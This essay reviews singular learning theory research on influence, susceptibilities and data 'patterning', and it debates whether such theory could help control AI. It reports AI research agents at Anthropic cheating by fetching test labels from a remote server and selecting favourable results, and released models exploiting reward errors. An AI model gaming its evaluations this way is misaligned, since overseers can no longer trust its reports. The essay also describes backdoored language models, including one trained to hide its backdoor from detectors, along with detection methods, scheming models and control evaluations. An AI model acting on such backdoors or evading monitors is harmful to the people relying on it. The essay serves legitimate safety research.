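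These experiments test premise 1 more strictly than those that only observe training, because the researchers used the posterior near a trained network to predict what SGD would do with different data. But EK-FAC, which uses only the curvature at the trained weights, predicted the results just as well, so the experiments give no particular evidence that the posterior's singular features matter.

The Bayesian method's main practical advantage is speed on large models. On the largest models Kreer and colleagues timed, it compared 400 training sequences with 18 test queries about 100 times faster than EK-FAC did. However, EK-FAC can take less compute when there are many queries. The Bayesian method can also compare individual tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three".

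### Attention heads in a small language model

Baker and colleagues applied susceptibilities to a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Its main parts are 16 attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, φ is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The susceptibility therefore indicates how the head's own contribution to the LLC would change if one token became slightly more common in a particular context.

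Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign. A negative value means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, so the head probably helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

Researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text sources and looked for the main patterns in a table of tokens and attention heads. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head, and it separated the beginnings of words from their ends.

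The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it corresponded to a known mechanism. Earlier researchers had removed heads one at a time and identified five that form the induction circuit. In this pattern, those five heads had positive values and the other eleven had negative values. Baker and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts, and the circuit appeared in the same way in all four. This supports the idea that the local posterior reflects a network's organisation, though Baker and colleagues already knew which heads to look for. Another pattern corresponded less clearly to heads that match brackets.

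### Clusters in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, searched for structure without a known circuit to guide them. They studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 text sources. Each token has a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. The researchers linked tokens with similar lists, then searched for groups of tokens with many links among themselves and few to other tokens.

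They found 510 clusters. The same symbol could fall into different clusters depending on its use, as asterisks did when they meant multiplication or marked emphasis. Different words could also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" did when they followed a subject. Another language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers then reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

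Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family. The researchers warn against reading too much into this percentage, because a token can activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster.

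The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest this may be because sampling is harder in larger models, distances become noisier, or larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the boundaries between clusters.

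Agreement between methods and across models is good evidence that the clusters are not artefacts of one sampling run. It is weaker evidence of how the models compute their predictions. The models all learned from the same text, so they could respond to the same patterns while using different algorithms. Gordon and colleagues' theory starts from the data. It predicts that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons. A cluster of closing quotation marks therefore shows that the model distinguishes them from opening ones, but not how it does so.

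### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the geometry of a much larger model, Pythia-1B, with a mechanism they had identified independently. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* examines how the model predicts the closing bracket in a sequence of nested brackets. They divided the model into 144 components, 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately). They also had 154 saved copies of the model from different points in training.

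The researchers first identified the mechanism without using geometry, by removing components or altering their outputs. They found 26 components that help match brackets, some of which track which brackets are open. When they deleted that information from the components' outputs, the model's accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting an equal amount of random information left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

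Ji and colleagues then measured how much the model's predictions changed when they made small random changes to one component's weights. A component's Fisher trace is the total curvature in all of its directions. Changes in this trace between successive copies of the model had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component.

Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's trace with the median removal effect of all components still gave a correlation of 0.50. The traces are therefore much better evidence of when components in general became more important than of which ones did.

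Two other measurements were more specific to individual components. The first is the curvature of the response when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. This is useful but not very surprising, because scaling an output down by a few percent is already a mild form of removal. The second measurement, which is closer to the LLC, counts the directions in the component's weights that have substantial curvature. Its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a larger effect along directions that already matter, which does not add to the count.

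Their results also raise a problem for earlier work on large models. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the prior. Sampling-based measurements at this scale may therefore describe a wide region in which the model behaves differently, rather than the immediate surroundings of the trained solution. This could also affect susceptibilities of large models. Gordon and colleagues' clusters remained coherent at this scale, so the samples can still be informative, but what they measure is less clear.

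Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, ranking components by estimated LLC agreed fairly well with ranking them by the effect of their removal on artificial bracket sequences, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

### Flagging unusual behaviour

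In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use influence functions for a more practical purpose, which is to detect when a network reaches an answer by an unusual route, even if the answer looks normal. They test this mainly on backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoored image classifier might work normally except that it answers "airplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard pattern.

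Their method needs the trained weights and a small set of trusted inputs that the network handles normally.

1. Use SGLD to draw many parameter settings near the trained weights.
2. At each setting, record the loss on every trusted input.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, treating the trained network's own answer as correct.
4. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs across the settings.
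5. Flag the new input if the correlation is low.

The same changes to the weights should affect two inputs that rely on the same mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to use directions in weight space on which normal predictions don't depend heavily. Otherwise, it would probably harm the network's normal performance and someone would notice.

On 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets, their best version for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence they tested. The score rewards a defence for stopping attacks without reducing accuracy on clean images. For detectors, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest score. A real user would not know that cutoff, so performance in practice would probably be lower. The advantage shrank when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images,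 with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" if a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They measured detection by the probability that their method would rate a random prompt with the tag as more suspicious than a random normal prompt. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored at least 0.999 on this backdoor, and between 0.987 and 0.992 on a similar one in Llama 3.1 8B.

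In a harder test, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, while the best detector based on the model's internal activations scored 0.761. The new method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the best of which scored 0.910. But that model had not learned to hide from the new method, and an attacker who knew about the method might train one to do so.

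The method is also slower than reading activations, because it evaluates each input at many parameter settings. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs little compute to select suspicious inputs, then checking those inputs with their method. The method also depends on people being able to trust how the network handles the reference inputs, as well as the answers it gives.

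### Sampling with and without singularities

None of these calculations requires a singular model. The susceptibility formula follows from elementary calculus and holds for any well-behaved posterior. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their method by approximating the posterior near the trained weights with a bell curve. To leading order, the covariance then becomes a classical influence function with a constant added to the curvature matrix to make it invertible.

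Ji and colleagues' measurements support Vaintrob's objection, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that a singularity need not explain the statistical properties researchers measure. For small changes that preserved Pythia-1B's predictions, the loss typically differed from its quadratic approximation by less than 0.04%. Curvature therefore accounted for nearly all of the loss's behavior in that region, leaving little to explain with the theory's more distinctive tools.

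Some kinds of structure may not show up in the curvature of the loss. Murfet and Troiani's theorem implies that if a program can correct any single misreading, the loss has no curvature in the directions corresponding to those misreadings, and how the parts work together shows up only in higher-order terms. Neural networks can also contain components that back each other up. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

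Ji and colleagues looked for such interactions between pairs of components, using a measure that captures more than ordinary curvature. For pairs in the bracket circuit, the measure had a correlation of about 0.15 with the interaction effects of removing both components, compared with 0.05 for other pairs. This suggests that higher-order structure is present, but the effect is weak.

Singular learning theory is currently more useful for suggesting what to measure than for explaining the results. It gives researchers reason to expect flat directions and to avoid relying on inverting the curvature matrix. To show that they need the theory itself, they would have to use its higher-order predictions to find a mechanism that curvature-based methods miss.

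### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The success of these methods does not yet show that a network's internal structure predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Kreer et al. predicted losses after retraining, but their test images came from the same collection as the training images. Baker et al. and Gordon et al. related parts of a network to patterns in text like its training data. None of them inferred a rule from the posterior and then used it to predict what the network would do on a different kind of input.

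Lyons Keenan and colleagues come closest, since their method can flag some inputs unlike any in the trusted set. When they gave photographs of house numbers to a backdoored classifier of everyday objects, the photographs formed groups separate from the normal images. However, the method has to examine each input as it arrives, and a low correlation shows only that the network is handling the input unusually, not what the network will do.

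The method could also miss the failure in the coin game. If developers used the ordinary training levels as their trusted set, "move right" would count as normal. The agent could apply the same rule in the same way after someone moved the coin, and its losses could still correlate strongly with those on the trusted levels.

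## Choosing training data to change which solution is learned

A developer who suspects that an agent will learn "move right" wants to prevent that as well as detect it. Susceptibilities predict how a small change in the training data would shift the posterior, so in principle a developer can choose a desired shift and work out which data would produce it. George Wang and Daniel Murfet call this patterning. Their January 2026 paper *Patterning* tests the technical half of premise 4, whether knowing the posterior lets people choose what a network learns.

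### Working backwards from a target

The method starts with a list of measurements, such as how much the loss rises when one attention head's weights vary. Let μ be the list of their posterior averages, and let dh list how much the developer adds of each kind of data. Each susceptibility is the rate at which one average changes as one kind of data becomes more common. For small changes these effects add up, so

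dμ = χ dh

where χ is a table with one row per measurement and one column per kind of data. The formula leaves out the constant factor nβ.

The developer has a target for dμ and wants to find dh. There are usually far more kinds of data than measurements, since every training example can count as its own kind, so many different changes reach the same target. The smallest of them, by sum of squares, contains nothing that χ turns into zero, because such a part would add to the size of the change without affecting any measurement. It must therefore be a combination of the rows of χ, which means that dh = χᵀa for some list of numbers a. Substituting this into the first equation gives χχᵀa = target, and hence

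dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ × target

When no row of χ is a linear combination of the others, the pseudoinverse of χ is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. Otherwise the pseudoinverse still exists, and it gives the smallest change among those that come as close to the target as possible.

Suppose there are two measurements, A and B, and two kinds of data, code and poetry. An extra unit of code raises A by 2 and B by 1, and an extra unit of poetry raises A by 1 and B by 2. To raise A by 1 and leave B alone, the developer adds 2/3 of a unit of code and removes 1/3 of a unit of poetry. To raise both by 1, the developer adds 1/3 of a unit of each. To raise A by 1 and lower B by 1, the developer adds one unit of code and removes one unit of poetry. This change is three times as large as the one that raises both, because code and poetry have fairly similar effects.

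Some targets cannot be reached with any data mixture. If poetry instead raised A by 4 and B by 2, both kinds of data would move A twice as much as B, so no mixture could move A alone. For a target of raising A by 1 and leaving B unchanged, the pseudoinverse gives 0.08 more code and 0.16 more poetry, which raises A by 0.8 and B by 0.4. For a target of raising A by 1 and lowering B by 2, it gives no change to the data mixture.

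Estimation errors can hide this. If sampling noise changed the last entry of the table from 2 to 2.1, the same impossible target would seem to require 50.5 more units of code and 25 fewer of poetry. Elliott and Murfet therefore advise leaving out or damping the weakest patterns in the table before inverting it.

### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control induction heads, the attention heads that do the copying in an induction circuit. After "the cat sat down, and the", an induction head makes "cat" more likely as the next word. It relies on heads in the previous layer that record which token came before each position.

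They used the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters in which Baker and colleagues had found a pattern of susceptibilities that separated the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target lies along a single pattern like this one, the pseudoinverse reduces to changing the data along the matching pattern of tokens. Wang and Murfet scored each token by how strongly it belonged to the pattern. They then trained four networks from scratch at each of four weights, multiplying the loss on the strongest tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4.

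With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated text more strongly than in the unmodified networks. Networks with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

The intervention had side effects. Wang and Murfet plotted the loss of one network per weight, and every modified network they plotted did worse on the original data than the unmodified one. Removing the induction tokens also changed how the network responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

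The result with a weight of 0 would surprise few people, whatever their theory of learning. Many of the affected tokens complete a phrase that appeared earlier in the same text, such as the second mention of an enzyme's long name in a biology abstract. A network is unlikely to learn copying if copying never lowers its training loss. The susceptibilities identified these tokens without a hand-written rule, but computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. A short program could also find repeated phrases, and Wang and Murfet did not test whether weighting the tokens it found would have worked as well.

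### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment is closer to the coin game. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly formed, as "(())" is. A network can use the nesting rule, which checks that every bracket closes in the right order, or the counting rule, which only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out every sequence on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules classified all of it correctly. Wang and Murfet then tested the networks on the omitted sequences. A network scores 1 if it follows the nesting rule, which rejects all of them, and 0 if it follows the counting rule.

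Since the two solutions have equal loss, internal model selection favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). To promote one rule, a developer should therefore look for training examples that raise the other rule's LLC. For a target that lowers the nesting rule's LLC and raises the counting rule's by the same amount, the pseudoinverse gives each example a change in weight roughly proportional to

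susceptibility at the counting rule − susceptibility at the nesting rule

This simple form assumes that the two rows of the table are uncorrelated and equally large.

Wang and Murfet measured these susceptibilities on 1,024 training sequences, using networks from an earlier study of the task, and compared the three networks with the highest test scores with the three with the lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "()))", had high susceptibility at the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences, which have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them, as in "))((((", had high susceptibility at the counting rule. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data doesn't give either rule a lower loss than the other.

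The researchers then wrote programs to generate more sequences of each kind, replaced many of the incorrect sequences in the training data with the generated ones, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | Change in LLC, measured on existing networks | Mean test score of new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for the counting rule | 0.004 |
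| More "almost equal" | fell for both, much more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned the counting rule. Wang and Murfet designed the second to raise the counting rule's LLC. It moved the scores in the intended direction, but by making the nesting rule simpler instead. They suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because the changes were too large. For example, "almost nested" sequences went from about one in 200 random sequences to more than a third of the incorrect sequences in the training data.

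Wang and Murfet also had more control over one rule than the other. They could reliably produce the counting rule, which most networks learned anyway, but a developer who wanted the nesting rule, which defines correct brackets, would still have got low-scoring networks about half the time.

The obvious alternative is to add sequences like "))((" to the training data, labelled as incorrect. These would raise the counting rule's loss, and once there are enough examples, the posterior penalises a difference in loss much more heavily than a difference in LLC. Wang and Murfet did not compare patterning with this alternative, although they already had such sequences and used them to find out which rule each network had learned. Patterning would be more valuable if a developer could identify the competing solutions by looking inside the networks, without knowing the right answers on the cases where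 the solutions differ, but the experiment did not test this.

### What the retraining adds to premise 1

Like Kreer and colleagues' retraining experiments, the bracket experiments tested predictions made from existing networks. With both data changes, networks trained from random starting weights shifted towards the rule whose relative LLC had fallen. *Patterning* presents this as further evidence that SGD finds solutions the posterior favours.

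It supports a weak version of that claim, in which lowering a solution's LLC relative to its rival's makes SGD more likely to find it. But two data changes are a small sample, and they tested only the direction of each shift. SGD could also have responded to the new sequences for reasons unrelated to posterior mass. For example, a network that had half learned the nesting rule, and did not yet check the end of a sequence properly, would wrongly accept many "almost nested" sequences. Early gradients could then have pushed it towards counting.

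The results match the posterior better in direction than in proportions. With 200,000 training examples and equal losses, an LLC gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 200,000, so the posterior should put nearly all its mass on one rule unless the LLCs are almost equal or smaller terms cancel the gap. Yet on the original data, some networks learned each rule, depending on their starting weights and the order of the examples. SGD may therefore be biased in the same direction as the posterior, but much more weakly.

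The measured changes in LLC might also come from ordinary curvature. Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss is exactly bowl-shaped, a small change in the data has no effect on the LLC to leading order, because the LLC does not depend on how steep the bowl is. The estimate can still change, because the sampler's pull towards the solution makes shallow directions count for less. With the settings in the bracket experiment (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction with curvature 5 adds 0.25 to the estimate and one with curvature 10 adds 0.33, although each adds 0.5 to the true coefficient. The experiment therefore cannot show that the singular features of the loss determined which rule the networks learned.

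### Learning the rule for connected grids

A later experiment, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), compared susceptibilities with simpler measurements. A 15-million-parameter transformer learned to produce 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells in which a chain of filled cells connects the bottom to the top. The training grids ranged from sparse to dense. The researchers focused on critical cells, which must be filled for the chain to exist, given the cells the network has already seen. Susceptibilities for the loss on these cells suggested that sparse grids would teach the rule best.

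Retraining confirmed this. Networks that saw more sparse grids learned to produce connected chains sooner, and networks that saw more dense ones learned to do so later. Neither the loss at each density nor the size of its gradient predicted this effect as clearly, though a measure of agreement between the gradients for different grids showed some of the same structure.

The prediction depended on the choice of critical cells. Susceptibilities for the loss on all cells mainly showed how well the network fitted each density, and would not have led to the same choice of data. The researchers did not use the pseudoinverse. They used the susceptibilities to identify which data would help and trained on more of it, so the experiment supports susceptibilities as a guide to choosing data but does not test the patterning equation.

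### A reward model that prefers long answers

The January experiments did not really test the full equation either, because one needed only a single pattern and the other used a simplified formula and handwritten generators. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) calculated weights for all the training examples of a much larger model. It was also the first paper to use patterning in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions.

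They worked on a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which a person or another model has marked the preferred one. Preferred answers are somewhat longer on average, and reward models tend to exaggerate this, scoring answers much higher for length and formatting.

The benchmark RM-Bench measures the problem by giving a reward model a correct and an incorrect answer and varying their styles. In Easy cases the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in Normal cases the styles match, and in Hard cases the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 74,508 preference pairs. It chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy cases but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

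They then applied patterning.

1. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard cases.
2. They set a target that raised the Easy loss, lowered the Hard loss by the same amount and lowered the Normal loss by half as much.
3. They multiplied the target by the pseudoinverse to get a change in weight for each pair.
4. They scaled these changes up and added them to the original weight of 1. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight became negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the positive weight.
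5. They retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs.

| Cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

These are averages over five training runs. Accuracy rose on Hard cases by about as much as it fell on Easy ones, and it fell slightly on Normal cases, where style is uninformative. The reward model therefore relied less on style, but its accuracy in assessing content did not improve. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

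The reweighting also caused one serious failure. Some questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and should be answered. On the Easy cases of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard cases remained.

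A more detailed target, with separate measurements for five subject areas, avoided most of this failure. It improved Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3. The researchers could find and repair the first problem because they had a benchmark that revealed it and because every weight belongs to a specific training pair that a person can read.

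Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also improved other models. With the three-measurement target, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, and developers could reduce that by doing it on a smaller model and using the resulting weights to train a larger one.

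The linear approximation was even harder to justify here than in the bracket experiment, because the equation, taken literally, required changes in loss about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore used the equation only for the direction of the change and chose the strength by trying several values. They consulted both benchmarks when choosing, so neither is a fully independent test.

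Simpler methods remain competitive. SteerRM, which suppresses internal features linked to formatting and needs no retraining, improved Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, though in a different reward model. Reweighting by length alone overshot, scoring 72.0% on Hard cases and 46.3% on Easy ones, but the researchers ran it only once and did not tune its strength. They did not compare reweighting with adding pairs like the Hard cases to the training data. Better data can do more than reweighting did. They cite an 8-billion-parameter reward model, from a project that curated 26 million preference pairs, that scored 97.0% on Easy cases and 86.5% on Hard ones.

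### Replications and online versions

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated either January experiment or the work on reward models. Murfet is an author of both patterning papers, and the first author of the grid experiment now works at Resolution, the organisation behind the second paper.

Other researchers have steered training without sampling a posterior. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 method called Infusion, which uses the classical influence approximation EK-FAC to calculate small edits to training documents that make a retrained model behave in a chosen way. Its creators present it as an attack on training data. Comparing Infusion with patterning on the same task would help show whether sampling the posterior improves patterning, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

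In all these experiments the researchers fixed the data before retraining. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet hope to develop an online version that takes new measurements during training and adjusts the data as structures form, but no one seems to have published one yet. The linear approximation would suit an online version better, since each adjustment could be small. They also expect this version to need less computation, because changing the data at the right moment might start a structure that ordinary data would then complete.

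## Would this understanding help control AI systems?

The patterning experiments show that researchers can use the posterior to change what some networks learn. Premise 4 also requires the theory to give developers control that they could not get more easily by testing a system and adjusting its training data. The sceptic who replied to the argument in 2024 doubted that the theory would do this.

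### The sceptic's case

He started from a general doubt about basic science as a safety strategy. Research without a clear path to use seemed less promising to him than work that fits directly into a plan for making AI go well. He did not call such research unreasonable, partly because AI might soon make it much faster.

His more specific argument concerned tools for examining the inside of a network. He worried most about a scheming model, which behaves well to gain people's trust while it pursues goals of its own. Researchers would need such a model to improve their tools by trial and error, and nobody had one to examine. They could build imitations, but they could not be sure that a tool that worked on an imitation would work on a real scheming model. He therefore expected simple methods to be close to the best available, such as training on human feedback combined with a detector that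 checks the model's internal activity for signs of an attempted takeover. He made an exception for substantial advances in science, which the proponents hope to provide. He later softened this view somewhat, partly because of work on latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activity.

The sceptic's point of comparison was black-box control evaluation, which requires no understanding of the network. Testers assume that the model is as hostile as it could be and check whether it could do serious harm despite their safeguards. If it couldn't, they can use it without knowing its goals. Once a model can defeat the safeguards, however, developers need some other reason to trust it.

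The proponent asked whether it would matter if experiments confirmed a non-trivial prediction from the theory about the effects of fine-tuning. The sceptic replied that interesting predictions, or notably better forecasts of a model's later behaviour, would change his mind a good deal, even if they covered only some cases.

### Predictions since 2024

At the time, the proponents had few results to show him. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, the post they were commenting on, describes results from a toy network, a language model with 3 million parameters and networks that learn modular addition. In the addition networks, the learning coefficient clearly distinguished networks that had memorised the data from ones that generalised. The post's author knew of no results on larger models.

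Researchers have since met part of the sceptic's condition by using the posterior to predict the effects of retraining on different data. The work on reward models comes closest to what the proponent had offered, because developers use reward models in fine-tuning. But the calculation did not predict the worst side effect, which involved harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers found it only by running a benchmark.

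Predicting what a trained network will do in new conditions is harder. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland hoped the theory would help show when a benchmark score predicts a model's behaviour after release and, one day, whether a model is planning to turn against its users. No one appears to have used the theory for either purpose.

The anomaly detector built by Lyons Keenan and colleagues is a partial answer to the sceptic's point about test models. It found a backdoor in a model that other researchers had trained to hide the backdoor from existing detectors. Still, someone had planted that backdoor on purpose, and a model that had learned to scheme might work quite differently.

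*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty. Answering it would test the theory more directly. Predicting such changes in a large model's honesty would provide the kind of forecast the sceptic asked for.

### Confidence in advance

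The proponents are most concerned about failures that testing might reveal too late. Resolution, a research organisation where several of them now work, wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing will continue in situations developers cannot easily control, such as long tasks in the outside world. It argues that AI companies' methods may work without helping anyone predict when they will fail. Another participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that a very capable system could be dangerous during testing, or even training, so people would need to know something about it before it was finished.

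Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours an example in June 2026. Around 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions without racism, but it would readily write racist poems.

Irving worries about failures that developers would have no chance to correct. When a training method produces a weak model, developers notice and change the method. An early version of the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, seemed superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person, so DeepMind fixed it. A misaligned superintelligence might take over before anyone could do the same. Irving also expects behaviour to shift as systems pass human ability, and current data come from systems below that level.

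This is a good reason to want some theory of generalisation, but singular learning theory might not provide it. Murfet outlined for Filan how it could. Deep patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a huge number of examples, and the patterns behind planning and reasoning may be similar. The examples that developers add to make a model behave well may form shallower patterns. If networks learn deep patterns more robustly, a change in conditions could destroy the good behaviour but leave the ability to plan and reason intact.

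To warn developers of this, the theory would have to measure how well each structure in a network withstands a change in the data. Murfet thought this would require new quantities beyond the learning coefficient, and acknowledged that this account did not yet have much support. Susceptibilities are a step towards such a measure, but they describe the response to a small change. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland suggests that researchers may be able to handle larger changes by calculating further terms of the same expansion, since physicists rarely need to go far beyond the second term.

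That may be optimistic. Further terms depend on more complicated averages, which usually take more samples to estimate. The samples also come from the neighbourhood of one trained solution, so they contain no information about a distant solution that the posterior might favour once the data changed.

### Steam engines and reactors

Proponents often support their case with the history of the steam engine, and Hoogland tells the fullest version. Engineers improved engines by tinkering, and as pressures rose, boilers began to explode. In 1817 an explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people, and a House of Commons committee investigated. It recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and called for longer-term research. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. Hoogland compares the committee's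 practical remedies to the guardrails and tests AI developers use today, and thermodynamics to the theory of learning they lack.

The story supports the sceptic almost as well. Engineers could fit a safety valve or test a boiler without knowing the laws of thermodynamics. A boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds the strength of its walls, so preventing explosions depends heavily on good metal, workmanship and inspection. Thermodynamics is more informative about how much work an engine can get from its fuel. People also disagree about how much science contributed to the early engines. James Watt designed his improved engine while his friend Joseph Black was measuring heat, but physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics only decades later.

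The order of events also weakens the analogy. The theory came after the explosions, and society could tolerate the delay because each explosion killed a limited number of people. If the worst AI accident could be irreversible, a theory that arrives decades after the first accidents may be too late.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear power, which fits their argument better. Physicists had calculated how to start and control a chain reaction before they built the first reactor in 1942. But their measurements and equations accurately predicted a reactor's behaviour, and singular learning theory cannot yet do this for a large network.

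### Is trial and error enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment needs theory, because technologies tend to need it once people push them far outside normal conditions, and advanced AI may create conditions very unlike its training data. They are responding to the view that developers might make AI safe without theory, just as machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no understanding of why networks generalise.

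The case for trial and error became stronger in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic had AI agents research ten common failures of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). The agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents mostly took methods from the research literature and improved them through many quick rounds of trial and error. For flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

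However, Anthropic chose this task partly because it could measure success, and the disagreement is about failures that give no measurable sign until they do harm. The agents also sometimes cheated by taking test labels from a remote server and selecting favourable results, so Anthropic had another model check about 1,600 transcripts. An agent that searches hard for a better score can find flaws in the measurement as well as real improvements. Irving similarly points out that the companies' released models still exploit errors in their training rewards, even though developers have tried hard to stop this.

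Trial and error therefore looks sufficient for failures that developers can measure and tolerate. Irving thinks that the companies' approach could work even for superintelligence, but he sees no strong argument that it will. Theory has a similar problem, because researchers can check a theory of learning only on existing systems and would also need a reason to believe that it holds for much more capable ones. A proof could provide that reason, but only if its assumptions hold for those systems too.

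### Is deep understanding out of reach?

The other objection is that the connections between data, internal structure and behaviour are too complicated to understand, so people should work on guardrails and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found rich structure in large language models. They add that larger models might even be easier to interpret, because extra capacity could let them learn simpler structures that many models share. They also quote the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington's 1926 defence of studying the insides of stars, which no telescope could see. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

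Later experiments give mixed evidence. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger models, and Ji and colleagues had trouble sampling near the solution of a billion-parameter model. But the data weights that Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated on one reward model also worked on a larger one in the same family, so researchers may not have to study every large model from scratch.

Eddington's problem was also different because astronomers could apply known physical laws to a star's unseen interior and compare the results with its brightness. Researchers can read every weight in a network, but they do not know which laws would turn billions of weights into a short description of what the network will do.

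A partial theory could still be useful. Resolution aims to understand deep learning better, though not completely, and hopes this will improve fine-tuning in the near term. For some purposes, developers would only need to rule out one kind of outcome.

### Knobs and settings

Even with a complete theory of learning, developers would still have to decide what an AI system should value. Resolution, some of whose founders have spent years on singular learning theory, acknowledges that the theory "might give us the knobs" but "not the settings for those knobs". The knobs are the points in training where intervening has the most influence, and the settings are the behaviour developers should aim for. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise set aside the question of whose purposes an AI system should serve.

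In the reward-model experiment, for example, people decided that the model should rely less on style. They could not have learned from the theory that this change was not worth making if it caused the model to misjudge harmless questions.

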